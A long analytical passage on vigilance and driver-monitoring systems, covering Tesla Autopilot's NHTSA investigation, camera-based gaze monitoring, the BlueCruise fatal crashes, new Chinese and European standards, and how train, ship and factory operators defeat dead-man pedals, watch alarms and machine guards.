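NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot suggests that weights were not the main problem. The agency opened it in August 2021 because Teslas had hit emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people.

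NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver would have had to react in 109 of the frontal crashes, those for which investigators had enough information. The hazard came into view at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them and at least ten seconds before in 19. At 70 mph a car covers more than 150 metres in five seconds. In 135 crashes for which the agency could identify the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

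Yet these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. Some may have had a weight on the wheel, though NHTSA doesn't report how many. Even without one, a driver could pass the sensor's check by nudging the wheel occasionally and still not see a lorry across the road.

NHTSA's figures don't show how much riskier Autopilot made driving. They include crashes but not the times a driver on Autopilot saw the hazard and braked, and inattentive people also crash cars they are steering themselves. NHTSA relied on the pattern of avoidable crashes and on a comparison with other makers' systems. It judged Tesla an outlier because Autopilot would operate in many conditions but had a weak check on the driver. NHTSA said this mismatch created a "critical safety gap".

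The steering wheel contributed to another group of crashes. Autopilot required some torque on the wheel to show that the driver was holding it, but a stronger pull switched off the automatic steering, often while the cruise control kept the car at speed. Drivers of Sydney's Tangara trains also had to keep the force on a pedal between two limits, but pressing too hard stopped the train, whereas pulling too hard on the wheel left a moving car with nobody steering unless the driver had noticed the change. In a detailed review of 446 crashes, NHTSA found 55 in which the driver seemed to have switched off the steering accidentally. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds later. The agency added that a system that resists the driver's steering and then switches off can discourage people from taking part in the driving. Other makers' systems paused while the driver steered and resumed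 afterwards.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model it had equipped with Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States, and sent them a software update. Teslarati reported that the remedy included further checks when drivers used Autopilot away from controlled-access highways, and suspension for those who repeatedly failed to show they were taking responsibility. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars, worrying results from the agency's preliminary tests, and a part of the remedy that owners had to opt in to and could easily reverse.

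That second inquiry still appears to be open. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers in the updated cars pay more attention.

### Learning the interval

The study that recorded Autopilot's alerts also tracked how drivers adapted to them. Mueller, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, ran it with colleagues there and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month as their own car. They covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 alerts. At the time, Autopilot relied only on the steering wheel and its controls to monitor drivers.

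| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts only, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 | up 26 percent |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | down 64 percent |

Over time, drivers triggered the silent reminder more often but let it escalate less often. Around these first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Drivers also spent more of that time looking away from the road and doing things like using a phone. After an alert ended, those who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner than at the start. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car would intervene.

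The result is better established for the silent reminders than for the later alarms, since only 72 alerts escalated that month. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver had 12 of the lockouts. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them two seconds after a lockout. The researchers examined behaviour only around the alerts, so they could not say how attentive drivers were for the rest of each trip. They also could not separate the effect of getting used to Autopilot from that of getting used to a new car.

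In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of the alerts, so most of these alerts were false alarms about hand position. By the fourth week the figure had fallen to 43 percent. The alerts had become more accurate, but only because drivers had their hands off the wheel more often. The false alarms may have helped teach drivers to treat the reminder as a prompt to nudge the wheel rather than watch the road. In at least 126 cases, drivers nudged it with a knee or another part of the body.

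The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road to the car's central touchscreen, where Autopilot displayed it. During first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77 to 56 percent, while the share spent looking at the screen rose from 12 to 32 percent. The shift lasted about three seconds before their gaze returned to the road.

Tesla's system was not unusual in this respect. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a companion study in which 29 people drove a Volvo with partial automation for a month. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than off. This was also true of the group that had updated attention reminders, although the groups differed in other ways and the researchers could not isolate the effect of the update.

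A driver who has learned when to nudge the wheel still has to respond himself, unlike one who uses a weight. If he faints, the nudges stop, and the car sounds its alarms and slows down. With a weight in place, it might carry on until it hit something. The device can therefore still detect incapacity, and often sleep, in a driver who nudges from habit, but it can't detect inattention. The habit also involves no object for a regulator to ban or a police officer to find. A touch-sensing wheel wouldn't prevent it either, because the driver does touch the wheel.

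The habit resembles that of the German train drivers who worked their pedals while drowsy, except that these drivers were mostly awake and busy with something else. It takes very little effort. At the week-four rate, a driver doing 60 mph would see a first-stage alert lasting about three seconds about once every three minutes. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting the alerts earlier and escalating them faster for people who keep setting them off, but they haven't tested this. Shorter intervals would leave less time to use a phone but would cause more false alarms for drivers who were watching the road.

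### China's standard for 2027

Chinese regulators have decided to shorten the interval and to stop relying on the wheel alone. They began with advertising. In April 2025, weeks after a widely reported crash, the industry ministry told nearly 60 company representatives at a meeting not to exaggerate what their systems could do, and many carmakers dropped "intelligent driving" from their product names. A draft revision of the traffic law would treat a car in assistance mode as a conventional vehicle, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026). The draft had its first reading in August 2026 and has not yet passed.

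The more specific change is GB 47955-2026, a mandatory safety standard that the government approved in June 2026 and that takes effect on January 1, 2027. By 车德钢's account, cars with partial automation must detect both hands off the wheel and eyes off the road, and the driver must not be able to turn off either check. The car must warn the driver after five seconds without hands on the wheel, compared with the 21 to 91 seconds that the cars in *Car and Driver*'s test took to shut down. It must also warn the driver after five seconds with eyes off the road, give a stronger warning three seconds later, and demand that the driver take control five seconds after that. If the driver hasn't responded ten seconds later, the car must bring itself safely to a stop. The sequence takes 23 seconds, in which a car holding 120 km/h would cover about 770 metres. Such a stop, or three of the stronger warnings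 within 30 minutes, locks the driver out for at least half an hour.

Because either check can stop the car, a weight on the wheel would no longer be enough for a driver who had fallen asleep, nor would a well-timed nudge for one reading a phone. Drivers may still learn the new limits as the Autopilot drivers learned theirs, particularly if a brief glance at the road restarts the timer.

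## Cameras that watch the driver

A driver who nudges the wheel while reading a phone will pass a steering-wheel sensor's check, but a camera facing the driver can show that their eyes are on the phone. Gaze is a closer proxy for attention than torque or touch, though it is still imperfect because people can look straight at a hazard without noticing it.

### From an infrared image to a warning

Small lamps beside the camera light the driver's face with infrared, which the camera registers and the driver can't see, so the system works in the dark. Software finds the face in each image and takes a series of measurements from it. The Federal Railroad Administration, which tried a commercial system on locomotive engineers, describes four:

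- head pose, the position and rotation of the head
- eyelid opening, for each eye
- estimated gaze, a rough direction for each eye
- precise gaze, which uses the pupil and the glint of the lamps on the front of the eye

When the eye turns, the pupil moves but the glint hardly does, so the gap between them shows where the eye is pointing. The system needs both head and eye measurements because people using phones often move their eyes without moving their heads. It gives each measurement a quality score from 0 to 1.

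The software then combines the gaze direction with a three-dimensional model of the vehicle's interior to work out what the driver is looking at. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford's system sorts gaze into zones such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen and the footwells. The system treats the driver as attentive only when their gaze is in the windscreen zone.

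Finally, the system needs a rule for when to warn. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E used a timer, giving a first alert after the driver had looked away for five seconds straight. If the driver still didn't look up, the alerts became more urgent and then the car braked, either to about 6 mph or to a stop. Looking at the road for 0.2 seconds was enough to reset the timer.

A timer like this takes no account of anything before the last look at the road. Someone who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and back for half a second would spend 89 percent of the time looking away and never get a warning. An attention buffer keeps a running score instead. Suppose that the buffer holds two seconds, drains at one second per second while the driver looks away, refills at the same rate while they look ahead, and triggers a warning when empty:

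- at the start: 2.0 seconds
- after 1.5 seconds looking at a phone: 0.5
- after 0.5 seconds looking at the road: 1.0
- after another 1.0 second looking at the phone: 0, and the car warns the driver

The timer would have reached only one second by then. A slower refill catches more drivers who keep returning to a phone, but also causes more false alarms for drivers checking their surroundings before a lane change.

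Drowsiness calls for a different measure, PERCLOS ("percentage of eye closure"), which is the share of a given period during which the eyes are mostly closed. "Mostly closed" usually means that the lids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. If a driver blinks 15 times in a minute and each blink keeps the eyes mostly closed for 0.2 seconds, the total is three seconds, a PERCLOS of 5 percent. Adding four slow closures of 1.5 seconds each in the same minute would raise it to 15 percent.

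Because PERCLOS is an average, it responds slowly. If the warning threshold is 12 percent, an alert driver who suddenly falls asleep reaches it only after about four more seconds with their eyes shut. A car doing 70 mph travels about 130 metres in that time. A system can shorten the delay by also reacting to any single long closure.

Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect only distraction. A separate drowsiness detector looked for changes in the driver's steering, so it worked only when the driver was steering.

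### Cameras against steering wheels

The American motoring organisation AAA compared the two kinds of monitoring on a Californian toll road. AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) covers two cars with infrared cameras, a Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester, and two that relied on the steering wheel, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3. (The Tesla had a cabin camera but didn't use it to monitor the driver.)

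Four AAA researchers took turns driving each car at 63 mph behind a lead vehicle, while a colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic. The driver let go of the wheel and looked at a marker until the car gave an alert, then held the wheel and watched the road for about five seconds before starting again. Each run lasted ten minutes. In one run the drivers lowered only their eyes, and in another they turned their heads down towards the centre console. They did both by day and at night.

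The camera systems alerted drivers after five to eight seconds on average, about 50 seconds sooner than the steering-wheel systems. Of the steering-wheel systems, the Tesla's consistently took 37 to 39 seconds, while the Hyundai's took from less than 20 seconds to about two minutes. Darkness made no notable difference to the cameras because of their infrared lamps. Low sun on the driver's face modestly delayed the cameras' alerts when only the eyes moved, but not when the head turned as well.

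AAA also reported that drivers in the camera cars spent about five times as much of their time engaged. It calculated this by crediting drivers with five seconds of engagement for every alert, so the figure mostly reflects how often the cars gave alerts rather than how attentive the drivers were.

In a third run the researchers tried to prevent alerts, using only their own head and eye movements and inputs to the wheel. Carey, in *Face It*, gives the resulting times as 2.25 minutes for the cameras and 5.65 minutes for the steering-wheel systems. Together with AAA's figures for the increases, these give the following averages:

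| Time between alerts | Camera | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Not trying to avoid alerts | about 7 seconds | about 57 seconds |
| Trying to avoid alerts | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 5 minutes 39 seconds |

The cameras' advantage shrank from about eightfold to two-and-a-half-fold. But the time between alerts probably overstates how long a driver in a camera car could ignore the road. AAA counted the whole interval as distraction, even though the researchers were varying where they looked to prevent alerts and presumably looked at the road some of the time. They also found the cameras harder to evade, and AAA suggests that the extra effort might deter drivers from trying.

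The figures may also be too low. In three of the four cars, the researchers lasted longer at night than by day, which AAA attributes to practice, and an owner has months to practise. The test shows what motivated people who know the system can do, but not how many owners try to defeat it.

Carey adds that neither kind of system switched off the automation after repeated warnings. But the researchers responded to every alert in the first two runs, so they would not have triggered a lockout like Autopilot's, which follows ignored alerts.

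### Covered lenses and safeguard ratings

Drivers who object to the monitoring can also cover the camera. In 2021 Consumer Reports found that Autopilot kept working with its camera obscured. A covered lens should be easy to detect, because the face disappears from the image. The system can be designed to treat a missing face like a released dead-man handle and warn the driver or stop the car.

Three years later, only some carmakers were doing this. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports tests of 14 systems from nine makers. Engineers covered the lens, hid the driver's face, and had the driver look down or let go of the wheel. In tests of hands-free systems, the driver also held a foam block the size of a phone. Under these conditions, a system was supposed to not switch on, or to give an alert if it was already running.

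No system passed every test. Ford's two systems gave an immediate alert when engineers covered the lens or the driver's face, but they did not detect that the driver's hands were full. BMW's system did not react when either was covered. Mercedes-Benz had no driver-facing camera. A misleading image is harder to detect than a missing one because it still resembles an attentive driver. *Car and Driver*'s testers had fooled the Cadillac's camera in 2021.

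IIHS rated one system, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. It wanted an alert that used two senses, such as a sound and a light, within ten seconds of the driver disengaging. Before 20 seconds, it wanted a third kind of alert or an emergency slowdown. Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began slowing after 16. Seven systems took more than 15 seconds to give an alert that used two senses.

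The Mach-E was among the cars rated poor, although Ford's systems came close to passing the monitoring tests and met all the alert requirements. The overall rating also covers matters such as emergency procedures and whether the automation will run with safety features turned off. Ford let drivers disable automatic emergency braking while using its hands-free system, BlueCruise.

IIHS tested how a system responds when a driver looks away and does not look back. Before it published the ratings on March 12, 2024, two Mach-Es using BlueCruise had been in fatal crashes involving other patterns of inattention.

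### Two crashes in hands-free mode

On February 24, 2024, a Mach-E on a San Antonio highway hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E, doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia, hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. BlueCruise was steering in both cases. Neither the Mach-Es nor their drivers braked or swerved.

Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this design because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and make the Mach-E brake for no reason. Emergency braking remained on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence in conditions like these. Each car therefore depended on its driver to notice a stopped vehicle ahead.

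The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car's monitoring module recorded where he looked in the last five seconds. The table compares the timer Ford used with the two-second buffer from the earlier example, assuming that the buffer was full at the start:

| Gaze, in order | Duration (seconds) | Ford's timer at the end | Buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
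| Screen | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Screen | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Road | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Ford's timer never passed 1.6 of the five seconds required, and the module classed the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence. The buffer would have run out 2.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 73 metres from the Honda. The car would have been too close to stop, but the driver might have had room to swerve, as the driver of a Chevrolet ahead had just done.

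The car had already alerted the driver twice for long glances away, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. That estimate appears slightly too high, because the first glance had lasted at least five seconds when the alert came, so most of it fell before the last 30 seconds. The alerts and gaze data show that he looked away for at least ten of those 30 seconds. He went back to the screen within seconds of the second alert, so a third might not have changed his behaviour for long.

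In Philadelphia the module recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. A photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a rectangular object, probably at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a man sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The camera, mounted on the steering column and facing the driver, could not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

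The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction, probably by the navigation system, and to overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia, it blamed alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The car's cameras were not designed to detect impairment. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

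The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and alert drivers early enough to keep those glances short. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation. Ford had updated BlueCruise since the crashes, but NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with the newer version, according to Shepardson.

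### How long a driver may look away

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, although the NTSB asked for one in 2020. NHTSA has continued its research and presented some initial results in November 2025, but it has not set requirements.

The European Union has required distraction-warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not the car has partial automation. When a driver keeps looking away, the system must warn them within six seconds at 20 to 50 km/h and within 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. UN Regulation 171, which Europe and many countries elsewhere use to approve partial automation, separately requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged.

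Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for cars sold in Europe, requires more for a top rating. Under its October 2025 protocol, the car must track the driver's eyes and warn the driver after three seconds of looking away. It must also detect repeated short glances away from the road that add up to ten seconds within any 30, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The car must detect a phone held in various places, including just below the driver's view through the windscreen.

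| | First warning for one long glance | Distance travelled at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP top rating | 3 seconds | 83 metres |
| EU rule | 3.5 seconds | 97 metres |
| China's standard, from January 2027 | 5 seconds | 139 metres |
| Ford Mach-E, 2022 | 5 seconds | 139 metres |
| IIHS requirement | 10 seconds | 278 metres |

Euro NCAP's rule for short glances is aimed at behaviour like the San Antonio driver's. None of his looks at the road in the last five seconds lasted long enough to reset the count. But he may have looked ahead for two seconds between the two alerts. That would have restarted the count, which then might not have reached ten before the crash.

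Carmakers have been moving away from relying on the steering wheel alone to monitor drivers. The NTSB had urged six of them to find a better method, and by 2026 it considered five of their responses acceptable. But cameras may also have more inattention to detect as automation improves. A 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, cited by the NTSB, found that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with earlier ones from the same maker.

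### Eyes the camera can't read

Gaze thresholds are of little use when the camera can't see the driver's eyes. Some dark sunglasses let infrared through, but others block it. The system then has to rely on head pose, and it can miss a driver who faces forward but looks down at a phone. AAA found that sunlight can interfere even when the driver isn't wearing sunglasses. A hand or scarf can hide part of the face, and a driver who leans or slumps may move out of the camera's view.

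Some people's eyes also open wider than others'. Suppose a system treats any eyelid opening below four millimetres as a sign of drowsiness. A driver whose eyes normally open ten millimetres has to close them by 60 percent to trigger a warning, but one whose eyes open six millimetres has to close them by only a third. The second driver will get more false alarms. Measuring closure relative to each driver's normal opening avoids this, provided the system learned that opening while the driver was awake.

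When the camera loses the driver's face completely, the system cannot directly tell whether the driver has collapsed or only leaned out of view. Braking every time this happens will stop drivers who are fine, but waiting for the face to reappear may delay the response to a driver lying unconscious across the passenger seat.

### Engineers who stand up

This problem is worse in a locomotive cab, because the engineer doesn't have to stay in the seat. In July 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration published a study in which researchers from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested two monitoring systems in a full-size simulator. Nine passenger-train engineers each drove a simulated night journey from Delaware to New Jersey and back, about two hours each way at 80 mph. The researchers made the journey dull to bring on fatigue, with no station stops and only a few speed restrictions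 and obstructions.

A single fixed SmartEye camera watched all nine engineers. Five of them also wore ETVision eye-tracking glasses, which have tiny cameras close to the eyes. Neither system gave warnings; the researchers wanted to know how good the data were.

The fixed camera tracked head position with high confidence for at least 85 percent of every trip. It also tracked eyelids well in the four engineers who weren't wearing the glasses. But it tracked pupils poorly for more than half of every engineer's session, so the system often had little basis for estimating where the engineer was looking.

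That casts doubt on the inattention the camera system recorded. The system logged 232 periods of more than five seconds in which an engineer was apparently not looking at the track. The five engineers wearing the glasses accounted for 213 of these, or about 43 each, compared with about five each for the other four. The researchers suspected that the glasses hid parts of the eye from the fixed camera, or that the two sets of infrared lamps interfered with each other. The five may have been less attentive, but a difference this large suggests that many of the 213 were errors.

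The camera also lost engineers' faces altogether, once for more than four minutes, because they stood at the controls, leaned back and moved around. The researchers pointed out that people move like this more when they are tired and trying to stay awake, so the camera was most likely to lose them when its data was most needed.

If this camera had been set to brake the train after 35 seconds without a reliable view of the head, the same limit as the German Sifa, it would have stopped the train at least once on seven of the 16 trips for which the study gives a figure, although no engineer had collapsed. A railway could avoid these stops by making engineers stay in front of the camera, but the NTSB criticised the dead-man pedal for confining them to their seats. Several cameras would cover more of the cab but cost more.

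The glasses moved with the engineer's head, but they still lost both pupils of one engineer for almost five minutes. They tracked at least one pupil for between 68 and 99 percent of each usable session. They recorded another engineer's eyes as closed for more than three minutes, but the video showed that the glasses had probably slipped. Engineers found them uncomfortable because the glasses had to be tight to stay in place.

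The researchers concluded that neither system was ready for use in a working cab. Nine engineers are too few to estimate error rates for a railway, and a system with several cameras might do much better. The fixed camera's eyelid tracking was promising for detecting fatigue, at least when an engineer was seated and wasn't wearing the glasses.

### Who else sees the pictures

The engineers readily accepted the fixed camera because it was small and they didn't have to do anything with it, but they were volunteers in a simulator. The Federal Railroad Administration notes that workers may fear reprisals from managers if a camera records them doing something prohibited, and that lorry drivers have often resisted cameras in their cabs. A car owner who dislikes being watched can usually leave the hands-free mode off, but an employee assigned to a cab with a camera may not be able to avoid it.

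One reply is to have the device alert the driver and then discard the image, so that no manager ever sees it. EU law requires roughly this of distraction-warning systems in cars, which may keep only the data they need, must delete it immediately after processing and may not make it available to third parties. Among workplace products, some fatigue-tracking wristbands show their results only to the wearer, while some monitoring glasses can email or text a manager when the wearer seems dangerously tired.

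Designers could also use radar, which works in any light and can detect breathing, heartbeat and movements of the head and arms without taking a picture. This would meet much of the objection to cameras and might reveal a driver who was drowsy or had collapsed. Radar would be much less useful for telling whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone just below it.

Keeping less data leaves investigators with less evidence after a crash. Ford's monitoring module kept only six seconds of gaze data and one photograph from the San Antonio crash, which is modest by the standards of workplace surveillance. The NTSB relied on that record to reconstruct what the driver had been looking at, and could read it only with help from Ford and a special tool from the monitoring system's supplier.

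## Why devices are defeated or left off

A vigilance device causes its operator discomfort, noise or delay on every trip, but the operator may work a whole career without facing the emergency it is meant for. Some operators decide they can do without the device, and some employers allow this.

### The pedal at Hinton

On the morning of February 8, 1986, a westbound Canadian National freight train passed a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, ran through a switch onto single track and collided with a passenger train, killing 23 people. According to the *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986), neither train braked, although each was visible to the other for some seconds. Foisy, the judge who led the inquiry, found that all three freight crew members were short of sleep. The engineer had slept for three and a half hours at most before taking over the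 train, and his health was so poor that Foisy could not rule out a heart attack or stroke.

The leading locomotive had a dead-man pedal. If the engineer let it rise, a whistle sounded, and six seconds later the brakes went on. But CN engineers routinely held the pedal down with a weight, and Foisy found that managers, unions and the regulator had long known this. Some engineers left the weight in place for entire trips, except when a supervisor rode with them.

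Nobody could establish whether the engineer had bypassed the pedal that day, and people who had worked with him did not know his habits. The inquiry thought a bypass was possible because the practice was so common and the train had apparently been out of control for so long. But his foot could also have held the pedal down if he was asleep or dying, as the driver's legs did at Waterfall.

The second locomotive had a better device, an alerter that CN called a reset safety control. CN had put the other locomotive in front because it had a "comfort cab", which an agreement with the engineers' union favoured. About a third of CN's locomotives had such cabs, but the company had not given those locomotives priority when fitting alerters. By 1985, seven years into the programme, it had equipped 459 of its roughly 1,800 locomotives with them.

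The inquiry found a strong possibility that an alerter in the lead locomotive would have prevented the collision. That seems fair, because a weight could not have reset the alerter, although a drowsy engineer might have, as the Marburg experiments showed.

The crews had good reason to want the better cab. They complained to the inquiry about noise, heat, seats, dirty toilets, the alerter and the position of the dead-man pedal. On the long climb before the collision, a freight train could run at full throttle for 100 minutes while its engineer did little except watch the track and the signals. CN supplied earplugs, but its managers maintained that the noise was not excessive. The company could have fitted alerters to comfort cabs first, so that crews did not have to choose between comfort and a safer device.

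CN's senior vice-president of operations told the inquiry that he had known of problems with the pedal for years. The company had adjusted its tension, tried strict supervision and tested an early alerter in the 1960s. In 1985 the regulator's staff inspected the pedals on 5,341 locomotives and found 750 (14 percent) inoperative. By the end of June 1986 the regulator had still not raised the matter with the railways' operating managers.

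### What operators gain

The inquiry identified only one motive for weighting the pedal, discomfort, but did not consider it a full explanation. An engineer who wants to rest a leg needs the weight for a few minutes, not for a whole trip.

Boredom may account for some of the rest. Crew members said they fought drowsiness by walking around the cab, talking or eating sunflower seeds. An engineer might therefore weight the pedal so that he could leave his seat to stay awake, which would disable the device meant to stop the train if he fell asleep. This is an inference from what the crews said about their work, and the inquiry did not report anyone giving this reason.

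Pay has a less direct effect. Foisy found that CN's pay and scheduling encouraged very long shifts, and that colleagues thought less of crew members who claimed a rest period. These conditions put tired people in charge of trains whose pedals were often weighted, but did not reward anyone for weighting them.

Operators also resent alarms that interrupt them when nothing is wrong. The crew of the cargo ship BBC Marmara considered their watch alarm "an inconvenient distraction" and often disabled it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Watch Officer Was Sleeping and Likely Drunk as Cargo Ship Grounds*. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) thinks people are poor monitors and often won't use the alerts that would warn them of trouble, as Marina Civil reports in *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*.

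Operators make many of these choices because they believe they do not need the device. Trips without an accident strengthen this belief, but they are weak evidence for it. If incapacity strikes once in 100,000 hours, as in the invented example earlier, an engineer who weights the pedal on a thousand ten-hour trips has about a nine in ten chance of completing them all without being incapacitated.

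### When bypassing pays

A simple model sets these motives against the risk of punishment. Let *R* be the relief an operator gets from bypassing the device on one trip, *p* the chance of being caught, and *F* the penalty. The operator bypasses the device when

- *R* > *p* × *F*

Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer would pay $5 a trip to be free of the pedal. A supervisor catches a bypass once in 500 trips, and the penalty is worth $1,000 to the engineer. The expected penalty is then $2, so he uses the weight. The railway could respond in several ways:

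- double the penalty: the expected penalty is $4, and he still uses the weight
- catch one bypass in 100: the expected penalty is $10, and he stops
- improve the pedal until the relief is worth only $1: he stops, although supervision hasn't changed

Better ergonomics reduces *R* on every trip, including the many that nobody checks. Stronger enforcement raises *p* or *F* but leaves the pedal just as uncomfortable, so the engineer still has a reason to defeat it secretly. CN's engineers did this easily by using the weight only when no supervisor was aboard.

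The inquiry recommended that railways dismiss, and the authorities prosecute, any employee who disabled a safety device, but a severe penalty has little effect when the chance of being caught is close to zero. The inquiry's criticism of CN's supervision was more useful. Managers did not hide their radar speed checks, and sometimes told the engineer about them by radio, because they thought covert checks would cause resentment. CN normally kept no record of a first offence, which made it hard to identify a second. Its competitor CP Rail checked crews without warning and told them the results afterwards.

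Making a pedal lighter to improve ergonomics can only help so much, because a limp leg can then hold it down more easily. An alerter avoids this problem, but frequent alarms give operators a new reason to bypass it.

The model leaves out the danger to the operator, who may die in the collision. Adding it gives

- *R* > *p* × *F* + *a* × *H*

where *H* is the harm from an accident and *a* is how much the operator believes bypassing the device raises the chance of one. An engineer who is sure that he never falls asleep sets *a* near zero, so even the prospect of his own death does not deter him. The model also assumes that people weigh costs and benefits each time. Many probably copy their colleagues or repeat what they did yesterday, so a bypass that began with a sore leg may continue after the railway has replaced the pedal.

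### Ships with the alarm switched off

A ship's bridge navigational watch alarm system works like an alerter with a longer interval. Under the international standard, the officer on watch must reset it every 3 to 12 minutes, as set by the master. If the officer doesn't, a light comes on, followed 15 seconds later by a sound on the bridge. If there is no response after another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is. If there is still no response 90 seconds later, it sounds for other crew members. The system calls someone else to take over but does not stop the ship.

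Holding down the reset button does not extend the interval, so placing a weight on it does not work. Crews can more easily leave the system off. The standard reserves that setting for the master, so when an alarm is off at sea, usually either the master turned it off or left it off, or other officers had the key or password.

In October 2024 the chief officer of the cargo ship Kairit, bound from Germany to Britain, sent a seaman to make a routine safety check and then fell asleep in his seat on the bridge, according to the *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025) by MSIU, Malta's marine accident investigator. At 6:50 a.m. the master came up and found him asleep with alarms ringing. The ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish cliffs at Stevns Klint, but the master turned it in time. MSIU found that the watch alarm was switched off.

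The alarms already ringing on Kairit's bridge had not woken the chief officer by the time the master arrived. A working watch alarm would also have sounded elsewhere on the ship and, even at its longest setting, would have alerted the master or a backup officer twelve and a half minutes after the last reset. At eight knots, Kairit would have covered about 1.7 nautical miles in that time. That may be too far in a narrow channel, but the ship had been in the traffic lanes since 5:05.

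BBC Marmara ran aground off Scotland in 2021 after the officer on watch, who had been drinking, fell asleep. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* lists three missing safeguards that could have prevented the grounding: a lookout, the watch alarm and intervention by the coastguard. The company required a lookout after dark and had a standing order on the watch alarm. The logbook recorded an ordinary seaman on lookout at the time of the accident, but MAIB found that the officer was alone. The crew had become used to falsifying such records to satisfy inspectors and the company's auditors.

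A more recent case involved the fishing boat Crystal Stream. At about 10 p.m. on June 5, 2025, the skipper declined a deckhand's offer to take the watch (MAIB, 2026). The skipper fell asleep at the helm some time after the last tow ended at 11:15. The deckhand, who was sorting the catch, saw the boat pass its harbour at about 11:45 and assumed the skipper had decided on another tow. Shortly after midnight the boat hit an underwater obstruction, and it was later lost. MAIB's *Safety flyer to the fishing industry* concludes a working watch alarm would have had a good chance of waking the skipper, despite severe fatigue. British guidance strongly recommends building a watch alarm into any autopilot on a fishing vessel.

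Under that recommendation, the alarm would start whenever the autopilot does, so a tired skipper wouldn't have to remember it or admit to needing it. But the alarm also has to work. Latvia's accident investigation bureau, TAIIB, examined a grounding in Scottish waters in which the chief mate had fallen asleep and the ship had run 1.6 nautical miles past its turning point. The mate and the captain, who both had an interest in saying that the watch alarm was on, said it had been in use, but it seemed to have failed or been set wrongly.

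No one knows how often ships sail with the alarm off. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) covers 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts since 2009. In 20 of them, the officer was alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, or the alarm was disabled, or both. The number with a disabled alarm could be well below 20. The figures also cover only ships that had accidents, so they leave out voyages where the alarm was off and nothing happened.

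### Machine guards and kill cords

The same problem is larger in factories, where many machines have interlocked guards that stop the machine when opened. In 2006 Germany's statutory accident insurers published a survey estimating that about 37 percent of protective devices on metalworking machines were manipulated, permanently or from time to time. The estimate is based on questionnaires rather than inspections, so it reflects what people in the industry believed, and it covers only one kind of machinery.

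Saving time is an obvious motive. A worker who is setting up a job or clearing a fault often needs to see the moving parts closely, but the machine will not run with its guard open. Unless the designer has provided another way to do this, defeating the guard saves time and may be the only way to finish the job.

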